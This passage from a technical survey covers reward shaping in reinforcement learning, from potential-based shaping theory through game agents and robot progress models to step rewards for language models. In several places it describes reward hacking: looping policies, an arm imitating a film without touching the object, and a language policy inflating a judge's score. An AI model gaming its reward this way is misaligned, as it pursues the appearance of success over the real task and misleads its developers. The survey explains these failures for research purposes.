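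The proof also relies on the policy having no control over Φ(s₀). Some researchers give potentials to actions as well as states, to recommend particular moves. The potential of the first action then remains after the cancellation, and the policy chooses that action. Suppose a designer wants the policy to start the corridor by stepping forward, and gives that action a potential of 1 and standing still a potential of 0. An attempt that starts forward and succeeds gets 1 − 1 = 0. An attempt that stands still for one move and then succeeds gets 1 − 0 = 1, so the potentials favor standing still, the opposite of what the designer intended. Forbes and colleagues note that designers have to correct the learned values afterwards to account for such potentials and restore the guarantee. Their earlier method for converting an arbitrary bonus into potential form has a related requirement. The bonus for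 a step must not depend on what the policy does later, which excludes bonuses assigned in hindsight.

A third difficulty arises when the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) observes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance keep changing. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. The added rewards still cancel if the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it. But if a network values the third cell at 1 when the policy enters and a retrained version values it at 0.8 when the policy leaves, the policy keeps an extra reward of 0.2.

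### The potential as a first guess

Many algorithms learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based bonuses leads to the same updates as leaving them out and raising each initial estimate by the state's potential, Φ. This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about future reward, and how much it helps depends on how accurate the guess is.

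The ideal potential for a state is the highest total reward the policy could earn from there. Learning would then be easy, but a designer who knew those totals would already have solved the problem. Ng and colleagues used an approximation instead. One of their test problems, as Klassen describes it, was an open grid where each intended move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves.

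On an open grid, the distance to the goal equals the length of the shortest walk. Walls can make that walk longer, so the designer has to decide which of the two to use.

### One gap in the lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested that choice on a 9-by-9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap lies between them, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt with no reward. In an easier task, a wall replaces the lava. The map changes with every attempt. The policy has no memory and observes only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area of cells around its position.

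They trained the policies with PPO and changed only the reward. The two main potentials were the negative of the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so each was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One used straight-line distance, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles, which the researchers computed from the full map. For comparison, a third reward gave credit for straight-line progress without penalizing retreat, as in the bicycle example. The researchers did 160 runs, with 10 random seeds per condition, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

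The table covers the lava task. Success is the average success rate over all of training, and early deaths are the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

| Extra reward | Success, 7×7 view | Success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
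| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line bonus, no charge for retreat | 0% | not run | 7.7% | not run |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping. The evidence for this is borderline in the wider view (p = 0.0499) and more convincing in the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed in either view, although the theorem covers both potentials.

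The reason seems to be how the unshaped policy fails. After about the first 100,000 steps, it mostly runs out of time instead of dying, and 88% of those timed-out attempts end on the near side of the lava because the policy can't find the gap. The shortest-path potential rewards each step along the route through the gap, while the straight-line potential often rewards moving toward the lava.

None of the 20 runs using the bonus with no penalty for moving away from the goal learned, in either the lava task or the easier one. The trained policies went round in a loop in nearly every attempt. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and gives a bonus of about 0.118 per round trip. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, this is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is comparable to what the policy would receive for reaching the goal. This reward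 used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the failure comes from the missing penalty.

The early deaths happen because the potential must be zero at every ending. These potentials are negative until then, so any ending gives a positive bonus. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava gives a bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best possible step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same discounted total whether the policy dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids lava. But a policy that has never reached the goal hasn't received the larger reward there, so stepping into lava gives the largest reward it can find.

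In another test, lowering the potential of cells next to lava made no difference to learning speed, and early deaths were slightly higher, at 56.3%. Such a warning is weak because the added rewards cancel. When the policy steps into the lava, it gets back whatever reward it lost by entering the cell beside it.

Shaping hurt performance somewhat in the easier task. With the 5-by-5 view, unshaped policies averaged 94% success over training, compared with 82% for those with the straight-line potential. With the shortest-path potential, seven of ten runs learned well, but three never learned because their policies got stuck in loops. In those three runs, attempts that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than attempts that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

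Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that a side effect of discounting was keeping some runs from learning. When the potential Φ is negative, standing still earns γΦ − Φ, a small positive amount. They added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, so that standing still earned a slightly negative reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown. One possibility is that the potential depends on a position the policy can't see, which makes future reward harder to estimate from its narrow view.

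These experiments used small grids and a single PPO configuration, so it is unclear how large the effects would be elsewhere. But they show that a bonus can do harm even if it preserves the best policy. The theorem compares the total rewards of finished policies, while training has to reach a good policy from a nearly random start, one update at a time.

### Learning with and without the guarantee

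In a harder environment, subtracting the bonuses later can prevent learning. Forbes and colleagues studied *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that policies usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. They tried several ways to keep this bonus from changing the goal. One method gives the policy bonuses throughout the game and subtracts them all on the last step, but policies trained this way never scored a point. To cancel a bonus, the deduction has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last.

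Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still worse than leaving the novelty bonus unprotected. A third method gradually reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its scores dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The method with the best results does not use the potential form. It adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which action looks better. It outperformed the unprotected bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038).

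*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but its results depended much less on the size of the bonuses, which reduces the tuning needed.

Bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the goal can also work very well, and OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, trained with shaped rewards, are a famous example. In the key-and-door world of Wang, Tang and colleagues, policies trained without shaping solved the task 2.3% of the time. When a language model wrote the reward function and revised it after trial runs, success rose to 97.6%, although those rewards weren't required to have potential form. The same procedure lowered success from 64.4% to 54.4% in a world with a gap in lava, and from 27.2% to 23.3% in one with four rooms. The key-and-door task has natural milestones,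 and a designer can reward each of them once. An agent can't collect a one-time bonus for picking up the key again and again, though the bonus can still make a worse route look better.

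## What rewards have worked for robots and game players?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go without any human games, learned from one number per game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had 21 separate rewards and penalties. Both learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves.

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, while a game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 decisions, each chosen from thousands of possible actions while much of the map is hidden. AlphaGo Zero also searched through likely continuations before each move, and training pushed its network towards the moves that came out best in the search. The network therefore had something to learn from at every move, even though the reward came only at the end.

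### OpenAI Five's rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the full list of rewards, and the main ones are below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
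| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map early on | −0.15 | The hero |

On this list, destroying a barracks or collecting 1,000 gold is worth more than winning. A hero keeps the reward for collecting gold even after spending the gold, so these rewards don't cancel as those from a potential do. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee doesn't apply.

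The list is safer than it looks, because Berner and colleagues subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate and never fight, neither earns anything from it. They also multiply every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so strong that late events would otherwise dominate training. After 45 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5. Most of the rewarded events are also steps towards winning, since a team has to break through towers to reach the ancient.

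At the start of the project, the developers chose the weights based on their knowledge of the game, and they made only minor changes later. The finished system won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

In a smaller experiment, they also tried a reward based only on winning or losing, which required raising the discount factor. The comparison run with shaped rewards used γ = 0.9993 per decision, which reduces a win 20,000 decisions away to less than a millionth of its value. The win-or-lose run used 0.99996, which leaves about 45%.

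To the developers' surprise, this policy learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. (A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80% of games.) The policy needed much more experience than the one trained with shaped rewards. It learned to coordinate fights late in the game but played the opening less well, as one would expect when the only reward comes at the end. The experiment was too small to tell whether the plain reward would eventually have produced a champion.

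### Why self-play makes a binary reward less sparse

A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so a win-or-lose reward doesn't show which moves were less bad. Against another beginner, the same player wins about half the time. In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the player, so the two stay evenly matched throughout training.

In self-play with a binary reward, nearly every group of games contains both wins and losses to compare. If a policy plays eight games with a 50% chance of winning each, the chance that all eight end the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1%. The reward on the Fortran problems described earlier was also binary, but nearly every group would have contained only failures at the start.

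Self-play only works if games between weak players sometimes produce a winner. If two beginners always drew, they would learn as little as from always losing. Self-play also makes the average reward useless as a measure of progress, since a policy wins about half its games against itself however strong it gets. Berner and colleagues therefore rated their policies against 83 fixed opponents. In training, OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

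### When side rewards are worth more than winning

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a much smaller strategy game, mostly against a fixed program that had won a 2020 competition. The policies received a reward of 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They also received 1 for harvesting a resource, 1 for producing a worker, 0.2 for constructing a building, 1 for each valid attack and 4 for each combat unit produced.

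Three combat units are therefore worth more than a win, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can earn more from side rewards than from winning. Discounting makes this worse, because at a γ of 0.99, a win 500 steps away is worth about 0.07 now, less than a tenth of the reward for harvesting one resource immediately. Huang and colleagues could have raised the reward for winning, but they avoided very large values because these seemed to make training worse.

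The researchers recorded wins and losses separately from shaped reward, and the two measures often did not match. Training runs that differed only in their random seed earned almost the same shaped reward but had very different win-loss records. Of two ways of controlling the units, one earned much more shaped reward by building more barracks, producing more combat units and harvesting more resources, but it won only about as often as the other.

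The shaped reward still produced a strong player. Huang and colleagues used the win-or-lose score to choose which training runs to evaluate. Choosing by the shaped reward could easily have favored a policy better at harvesting than at winning. The best policy, trained for 63 hours on a single machine, won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 programs.

Huang and Ontañón's action guidance keeps the two rewards separate during training as well. Helper agents learn from shaped rewards, while the main agent learns only from the sparse one. At first the main agent often takes the actions a helper would take, which leads it to situations where it can win. It relies on the helpers less as training goes on, much as some designers reduce a judge's weight during training. A helper that harvests too much can waste the main agent's time, but the main agent still gets no reward for harvesting.

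### Turning failures into successes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm to move a box by changing the goals of failed attempts afterwards. Self-play can't make this task easier because the arm has no opponent.

The researchers trained a simulated arm on three tasks. In pushing, the arm moves a box to a target position on a table with its gripper locked. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a target in the air. The reward was binary, with values of −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The arm received −1 for every step on which the object was away from the target and 0 when it was close enough.

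The policy receives the target position as part of its input. Suppose the target is 60 cm away and the puck stops at 45 cm. The algorithm stores the attempt as it happened, with a reward of −1 at every step. It also stores a copy with the target changed to 45 cm and the rewards recomputed. The last step in the copy earns 0, which gives the policy an example of a successful 45 cm shot. The copy is accurate because the puck's motion doesn't depend on where the target was. After many such shots, the policy has examples at many distances and can generalise from them to 60 cm.

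The method requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions the policy chose for a different goal. It also requires a program that can determine which goal an attempt reached, which is easy when the goal is a position.

Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the policies solved all three almost perfectly. In pick-and-place, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, although the researchers later found they could avoid this by placing some targets on the table. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

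Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with several simple shaped ones. Some depended on the distance between object and target after each step, and others on how much the step reduced that distance. The agent solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

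They suggest two reasons. First, success depends only on whether the object ends up within a certain radius of the target, so a policy can improve its average distance without succeeding more often. Second, the shaped rewards penalise clumsy attempts. The shaped reward that worked best was minus the squared distance. If the arm leaves a box 20 cm from the target, the reward is −(0.2²) = −0.04 per step. A 10 cm push in a random direction lowers the average reward to −(0.04 + 0.1²) = −0.05. An arm that can't yet aim therefore does better by not touching the box, and in some experiments that is what it learned. Under the binary reward, the arm gets −1 per step whether it leaves the box alone or pushes it badly, so it isn't penalised for trying.

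This doesn't rule out shaping for robot arms. The shaped rewards replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, and they used little knowledge of the tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work that trained an arm to stack bricks with a reward of five carefully weighted terms.

### Binary rewards for robots that already succeed

Many recent robot policies can do much of a task before reinforcement learning begins. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start by training it to imitate demonstrations by human operators.

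Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, improved two vision-language-action models with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. They kept the large model fixed and, for each task, trained a small network that added corrections to the large model's actions. At first they kept the corrections small, so that the robot stayed close to behaviour that already worked. Half of every training batch came from the large model's successful attempts.

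They then recorded attempts in which the large model acted for a random number of steps before the small network took over and finished the task. Finally, they trained the large model to imitate these recordings, so the binary reward trained only the small networks.

The evaluation covered 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 attempts per task. The average success rate rose from 93.4% to 97.2% for the model π0 and from 91.8% to 99.2% for OpenVLA. In a related test, a model that imitated only its own successful attempts did worse than one trained on the corrected recordings, and it failed to generalise to new tasks. A model trained on its own successes can end up repeating what it already does, whereas the small networks had found better ways to do the tasks.

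A binary reward is hardly sparse for a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten. Learning is harder when a policy rarely or never succeeds, and researchers have tried using learned models to reward progress in such cases.

### Learned measures of progress

A progress model estimates from images of an attempt how much of the task the robot has completed. It needs to recognise failures, but most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore created failures in a simulator by switching off collision avoidance, closing the gripper on empty air, and twisting the arm in transit until it dropped the object. Their progress labels rise until the failure and then fall.

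On DenseReward's test data, its scores were off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the best competing model and 0.366 for Robometer, which learns from both progress labels and comparisons between attempts. But the correct answers followed DenseReward's own definition of progress, which puts models trained on other definitions at a disadvantage. In a more informative test, DenseReward was trained without examples of failure, and its error rose to 0.131.

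For reinforcement learning in simulation, Fang and colleagues kept the success reward of 1 and added a progress score after every five actions. They multiplied each score by 5 divided by the maximum number of actions in an attempt, so the scores can add up to at most 1. Before discounting, an attempt that looks finished throughout but never succeeds can therefore earn no more than the success reward alone. Policies trained with both rewards did as well as or better than policies trained only on success.

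On a physical arm, the policy received a reward of −1 plus the progress score at each decision, without the −1 on the last decision if it completed the task. Since the score never exceeds 1, a robot can't build up a positive reward by waiting near the goal. Adding the progress score raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, but each figure comes from only ten trials. Across both tasks, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the progress score and 10 of 20 without it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.19).

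In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained another progress model, which works out the remaining steps of the task before giving a score. They compared it with Robometer and a third model, RoboDopamine, as the reward for training a policy on two simulated tasks. On the easier task, ProcVLM and Robometer led to similar success rates and RoboDopamine to a slightly higher one. On the harder task, ProcVLM did best, followed by Robometer, while RoboDopamine brought little improvement.

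ProcVLM was also used to mark the more and less useful parts of 50 demonstrations of a physical robot stacking bowls. After 5,000 training steps, the robot trained with these labels scored 62.5% on a graded measure of success, compared with 37.5% for plain imitation of the same demonstrations. After 10,000 steps, the scores were 83.3% and 70.8%. These experiments suggest that progress scores contain useful information, but the main comparisons don't include a policy trained on a binary reward. Also, all the Robometer results given here come from developers of competing models.

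### A yes-or-no question for the model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) that vision-language models are better at answering questions about images than at giving precise scores. In their method, VLMeg, they ask such a model only whether the robot has completed the task.

The researchers adapt a video generator with three to five real demonstrations. For each attempt, the generator produces a short video of how a successful attempt from the same starting position might look. VLMeg compares the robot's camera images with the last part of this video. If none is similar enough, the attempt counts as a failure and VLMeg doesn't query the vision-language model. Otherwise, the model (GPT-5.5) receives the first image of the attempt, the last frame of the video and the most similar image from the attempt, and outputs 1 or 0.

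In a test with 20 images of a faucet, reference images raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100%. But when the arm was in a different position from the one in the reference, the model recognised only 20% of the successes. A yes-or-no judge can still be badly wrong, and VLMeg depends on showing the model images it can handle.

VLMeg also has a dense bonus for following the generated film. One part rewards increasing similarity to the next target frame, and another rewards reaching a later frame than before. The second part can't reward the same frame twice, which prevents the kind of loop that ruined the bicycle policy. The total reward at each step is this bonus plus 10 times the yes-or-no answer.

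Liu and colleagues report that DenseReward succeeded more often than five competing methods, including Robometer, on 12 simulated tasks. It also did better than the one competitor they tested on three tasks with a physical arm. In these tests, the competing models had to supply the whole reward, whereas DenseReward worked alongside a separate success signal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well progress scores work as a supplement to such a signal.

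The ablations show why VLMeg needs both parts. A robot given only the bonus could earn a high reward by moving its arm as in the film without touching the object. Learning was too slow with only the yes-or-no reward.

The researchers also tried weights of 1 and 50 for the success reward on two tasks. A weight of 1 led to poor learning on one task and slow learning on the other. A weight of 50 worked well on the first task but was unstable and much worse on the second. Dividing the total reward by the success weight gives S + wJ, where w is 1 and 0.02 for these two weights and 0.1 for the weight they chose. These values can't be reused for a language model because VLMeg's bonus isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. But the experiment shows that a dense reward can be too small to help or large enough to distract from the task.

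### A model's preferences as a potential

Müller and Kudenko take a different approach to unreliable judges in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). They show a small vision-language model pairs of images and ask which is closer to the goal. They use the answers to train a network that scores each image, and that score is the potential in the shaping formula. Reaching the goal earns 1 and the potential never exceeds 0.9, so a step into the goal earns at least 0.1 even if it loses all of the potential. When they retrain the network, they recompute all the stored bonuses so that both terms of each bonus come from the same version of the potential.

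The judges were not very accurate, scoring between 47.7% and 75.3% across seven tasks. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whichever image came second.

On five tasks, Müller and Kudenko compared the potential with an existing method that adds the learned scores directly to the success reward. With five training runs per method and task, the potential sped up learning on all five tasks. Adding the scores directly helped about as much on two tasks but kept policies from learning to perform well on the other three. On the two tasks where the judge was no better than a fixed choice, the potential still improved slightly on the success reward alone.

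They then replaced the judge with a program whose accuracy they could set, and did 20 runs at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Even when every answer was wrong, the policies still learned the task, though they started slowly. This fits the shaping theorem, although the lava experiments show that a bad potential can do more harm in other environments.

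### What carries over to language models

The simplest lesson to copy from the strategy game is to choose among trained models by their success rate rather than their training reward. Language models can also get some of the benefit of self-play if developers select mathematics problems that the model solves about half the time, so that it has both successes and failures to learn from. Starting from a capable model helps because it makes those successes more likely.

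Relabelling works for some reasoning tasks but not others. Attempt C in the Countdown table made 24 instead of 25, so a program can relabel it as a correct solution to the same puzzle with 24 as the target. A failed proof usually can't be relabelled this way, because an argument with a false step in the middle may not prove anything of interest, and finding out what it does prove can be as hard as the original problem.

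Potentials are also harder to use, because GRPO with one reward per attempt cancels them. A developer could switch to an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, but would then need a score for every half-finished argument.

That score is the main difference. A box's distance from its target can be measured directly, as can a tower's remaining health in Dota 2. These measurements can reward the wrong thing, but a policy can change them only by moving the box or damaging the tower. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how close an argument is to being right. A judge has to estimate it from text that the policy wrote, and the policy can change that text to raise the score without improving the argument. Robots scored from camera images have a mild form of this problem. For example, the arm described earlier copied the film without touching the object.

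## Does rewarding the reasoning steps help language models?

A reader can check an argument line by line, even when it is unfinished. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison between supervising a language model's final answers and supervising its reasoning steps. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correctly answered problems, how often human raters found at least one wrong step.

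Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. The steps before it were labelled right, and that step and all later ones were labelled wrong. A process reward model learned to predict these labels. The researchers also trained a second scorer on final answers alone to predict, after each step, whether the answer would be right. In their version of reinforcement learning, the policy generated 96 candidates, a scorer picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate it. The process reward model picked the best candidate at every step, while the second scorer picked the best whole solution.

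| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward from the answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
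| Imitation, then reward from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the policy trained on final answers was right about as often as the one trained to imitate human solutions, but more of its right answers contained a wrong step. The step figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. Training the scorer on step labels instead of final answers brought no gain. The predictions of the scorer trained on final answers even agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. In school arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so spotting wrong steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. The process reward model, the scorer trained on step labels, also had few labels to learn from, covering only 1,560 solutions.

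In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI got a clearer result with harder problems and far more labels. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and models built on GPT-4. Their labelers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The labelers spent most of their time on solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly with the current reward model, because these had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

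The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 scores about 0.26, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent American school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

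These two scorers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which every scorer was trained on the same solutions. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers. The scorer trained on step labels still performed best. Among scorers trained on only one label per solution, the one that used the large model's labels did better than the one that used answer checks. The large model can give a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, so part of the advantage of step labels probably comes from catching such solutions.

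### Picking answers and training on scores

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and the reward models only chose among them. They found that step labels produce a better reward model, but they didn't test whether a policy improves when trained on its scores.

A scorer's mistakes can do more harm in training than in picking the best of several solutions, because a policy changes in response to its reward. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives top marks to one solution in 1,000. If we pick the best of ten, such a solution will be among them about 1% of the time. But if a policy trains on the scores, all such solutions become more likely, and after enough updates they may no longer be rare. *VeriGate* (2026) warns for this reason against relying on process reward models as the main reward. Picking from a very large set carries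 a similar risk, since 1,860 solutions would usually include one that is wrongly given top marks. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model was evidently good enough that this didn't matter much, because its lead over the majority vote kept growing with the number of solutions.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels are expensive, so most later work generates labels with a program. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, has a language model continue from a given step several times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step is labeled 0.75. This requires only a way to check answers, but it is slow and imprecise. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step attempt requires 80 continuations, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 when the true success rate is 0.5.

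The success rate also differs from a human labeler's judgment. A correct step gets a low score if the model can't use it, and a wrong step gets a high score if the model usually notices and corrects the mistake.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) gives a step credit for the *change* in this success rate, using continuations from a second model instead of the policy. The critic that Kumar and colleagues trained for tool use gives the same kind of credit. The table uses made-up success rates to show this credit for two attempts at the Countdown puzzle with the numbers 12, 5, 4 and 3 and the target 25.

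| Attempt | Step | Rate before | Rate after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| | 4 × 7 = 28 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| | 28 − 3 = 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Failed | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| | 11 + 3 = 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single operation on 11 and 3 gives 25, so step-by-step rewards penalize only the second step of the failed attempt and still credit the good first step. A reward based only on the final answer would penalize all three steps equally.

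The reward should be the change in the success rate, not the rate itself. After 12 − 5 = 7, a line such as "so we now have 7" leaves the rate at 0.75. Rewarding the rate itself would give the policy another 0.75 for a line that adds nothing.

### Which step rewards leave the goal unchanged

The credits in the table have the potential form from the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Take the estimated success rate as the potential Φ and set it to zero once the attempt has ended. The success reward S arrives with the last step. Without discounting, the last step then earns S − Φ and every earlier step earns the change in Φ, which gives exactly the credits above. They add up to

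S − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the untouched puzzle. Both attempts start at 0.5, so the solved one totals 0.5 and the failed one −0.5. They are still 1 apart, as they are under the success reward alone.

This holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they stay fixed during training. Like any potential, they help only algorithms that assign credit to each step separately.

A bonus for the quality of the finished reasoning doesn't have the potential form, because nothing cancels it after the attempt ends. If a designer subtracted it, every attempt at a puzzle would have the same total bonus, and the judge's scores wouldn't affect GRPO's updates.

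Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim a guarantee for a bonus of this kind. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compare pairs of reasoning texts for structure, efficiency and soundness, using only texts with a right final answer. From 103,000 such pairs they trained a thinking reward model. During reinforcement learning the reward is

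R = S × (0.8 + 0.2q)

where q is the thinking score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1. Their theorem holds that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as S alone.

Two attempts from the first Countdown table refute this claim. Attempt A solves the puzzle with a clear explanation, and attempt B solves it after a page of muddle. If q is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, their rewards under R are 0.96 and 0.84. A policy that always writes B is therefore worse under R than one that always writes A, although the two are equally good under S. The thinking reward is meant to score A above B, and any reward that does so must also rank these two policies differently.

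The proof mishandles the potential at the end of the attempt. Zhang, Li and colleagues define the potential as the thinking score of the text so far, provided the final answer is right. They add up the changes in potential, which gives the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The starting potential is zero, so the sum is the thinking score of the finished text, which they keep as the bonus. But the theorem they cite requires the final potential to be zero. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer is right, which isn't yet settled halfway through the attempt.

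So the thinking reward changes the goal, and it can favour clear reasoning over frequent success when the two conflict. But it may still be useful. Compared with training on S alone, it raised average scores for three models by 2.0 to 3.8 points on mathematics and by 2.1 to 3.9 points on science and general reasoning, and these gains don't depend on the theorem.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, make a more cautious claim. They train a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. During training, the model must give a short answer before and after this tool call. An answer checker scores each answer as −1, 0 or +1, and the tool call gets credit for the difference between the two scores. Feng, Wu and colleagues state the condition that the potential must be zero at the end. They add that they normalise the credit over groups of attempts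 and that the short answers only approximate the value of a position. They therefore present the theorem as "a soundness argument" and claim no guarantee for the full method.

This caution is justified because they use only one part of the sum. A model that is wrong before the tool call and right afterwards gets +2, while a model that is right both times gets 0. With a complete set of potential-based bonuses, both would get the same total. So the policy could in principle earn more by giving a wrong answer before the tool call even when it could give the right one. The incentive to do this is small, since this part of the training objective has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the final answer.

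Rewarding a change in score does seem to work better than rewarding a high score. When Feng, Wu and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. With the sum, a model gets a higher reward by writing down an answer early, because both probes then copy it.

### What final answers already teach about steps

There is also a theoretical case that step rewards are often unnecessary. Sullivan and Koller (2025) show in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO gives credit to steps even when the only reward is for the final answer.

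Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the puzzle. Four begin with 12 − 5 = 7, and three of these succeed. The other four begin with 12 − 3 = 9, and one succeeds. Half of all attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Training raises the probability of the opening 12 − 5 = 7 three times and lowers it once, for an average advantage of +0.5. The average for the opening 12 − 3 = 9 is −0.5.

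The credit for progress is the change in the success rate, which rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.75 after 12 − 5 = 7. Dividing this change of +0.25 by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.5, gives +0.5 again. Comparing rewards within the group therefore gives the step the same credit as Math-Shepherd's continuations would, without anyone scoring a step.

This only works for steps that several attempts share. Sullivan and Koller report that attempts in the same group do share steps in real training. But two long solutions to a hard problem may diverge within a sentence or two, and every later step then gets the outcome of its own attempt. When every attempt in a group fails, the implicit step rewards are all zero, like the explicit ones.

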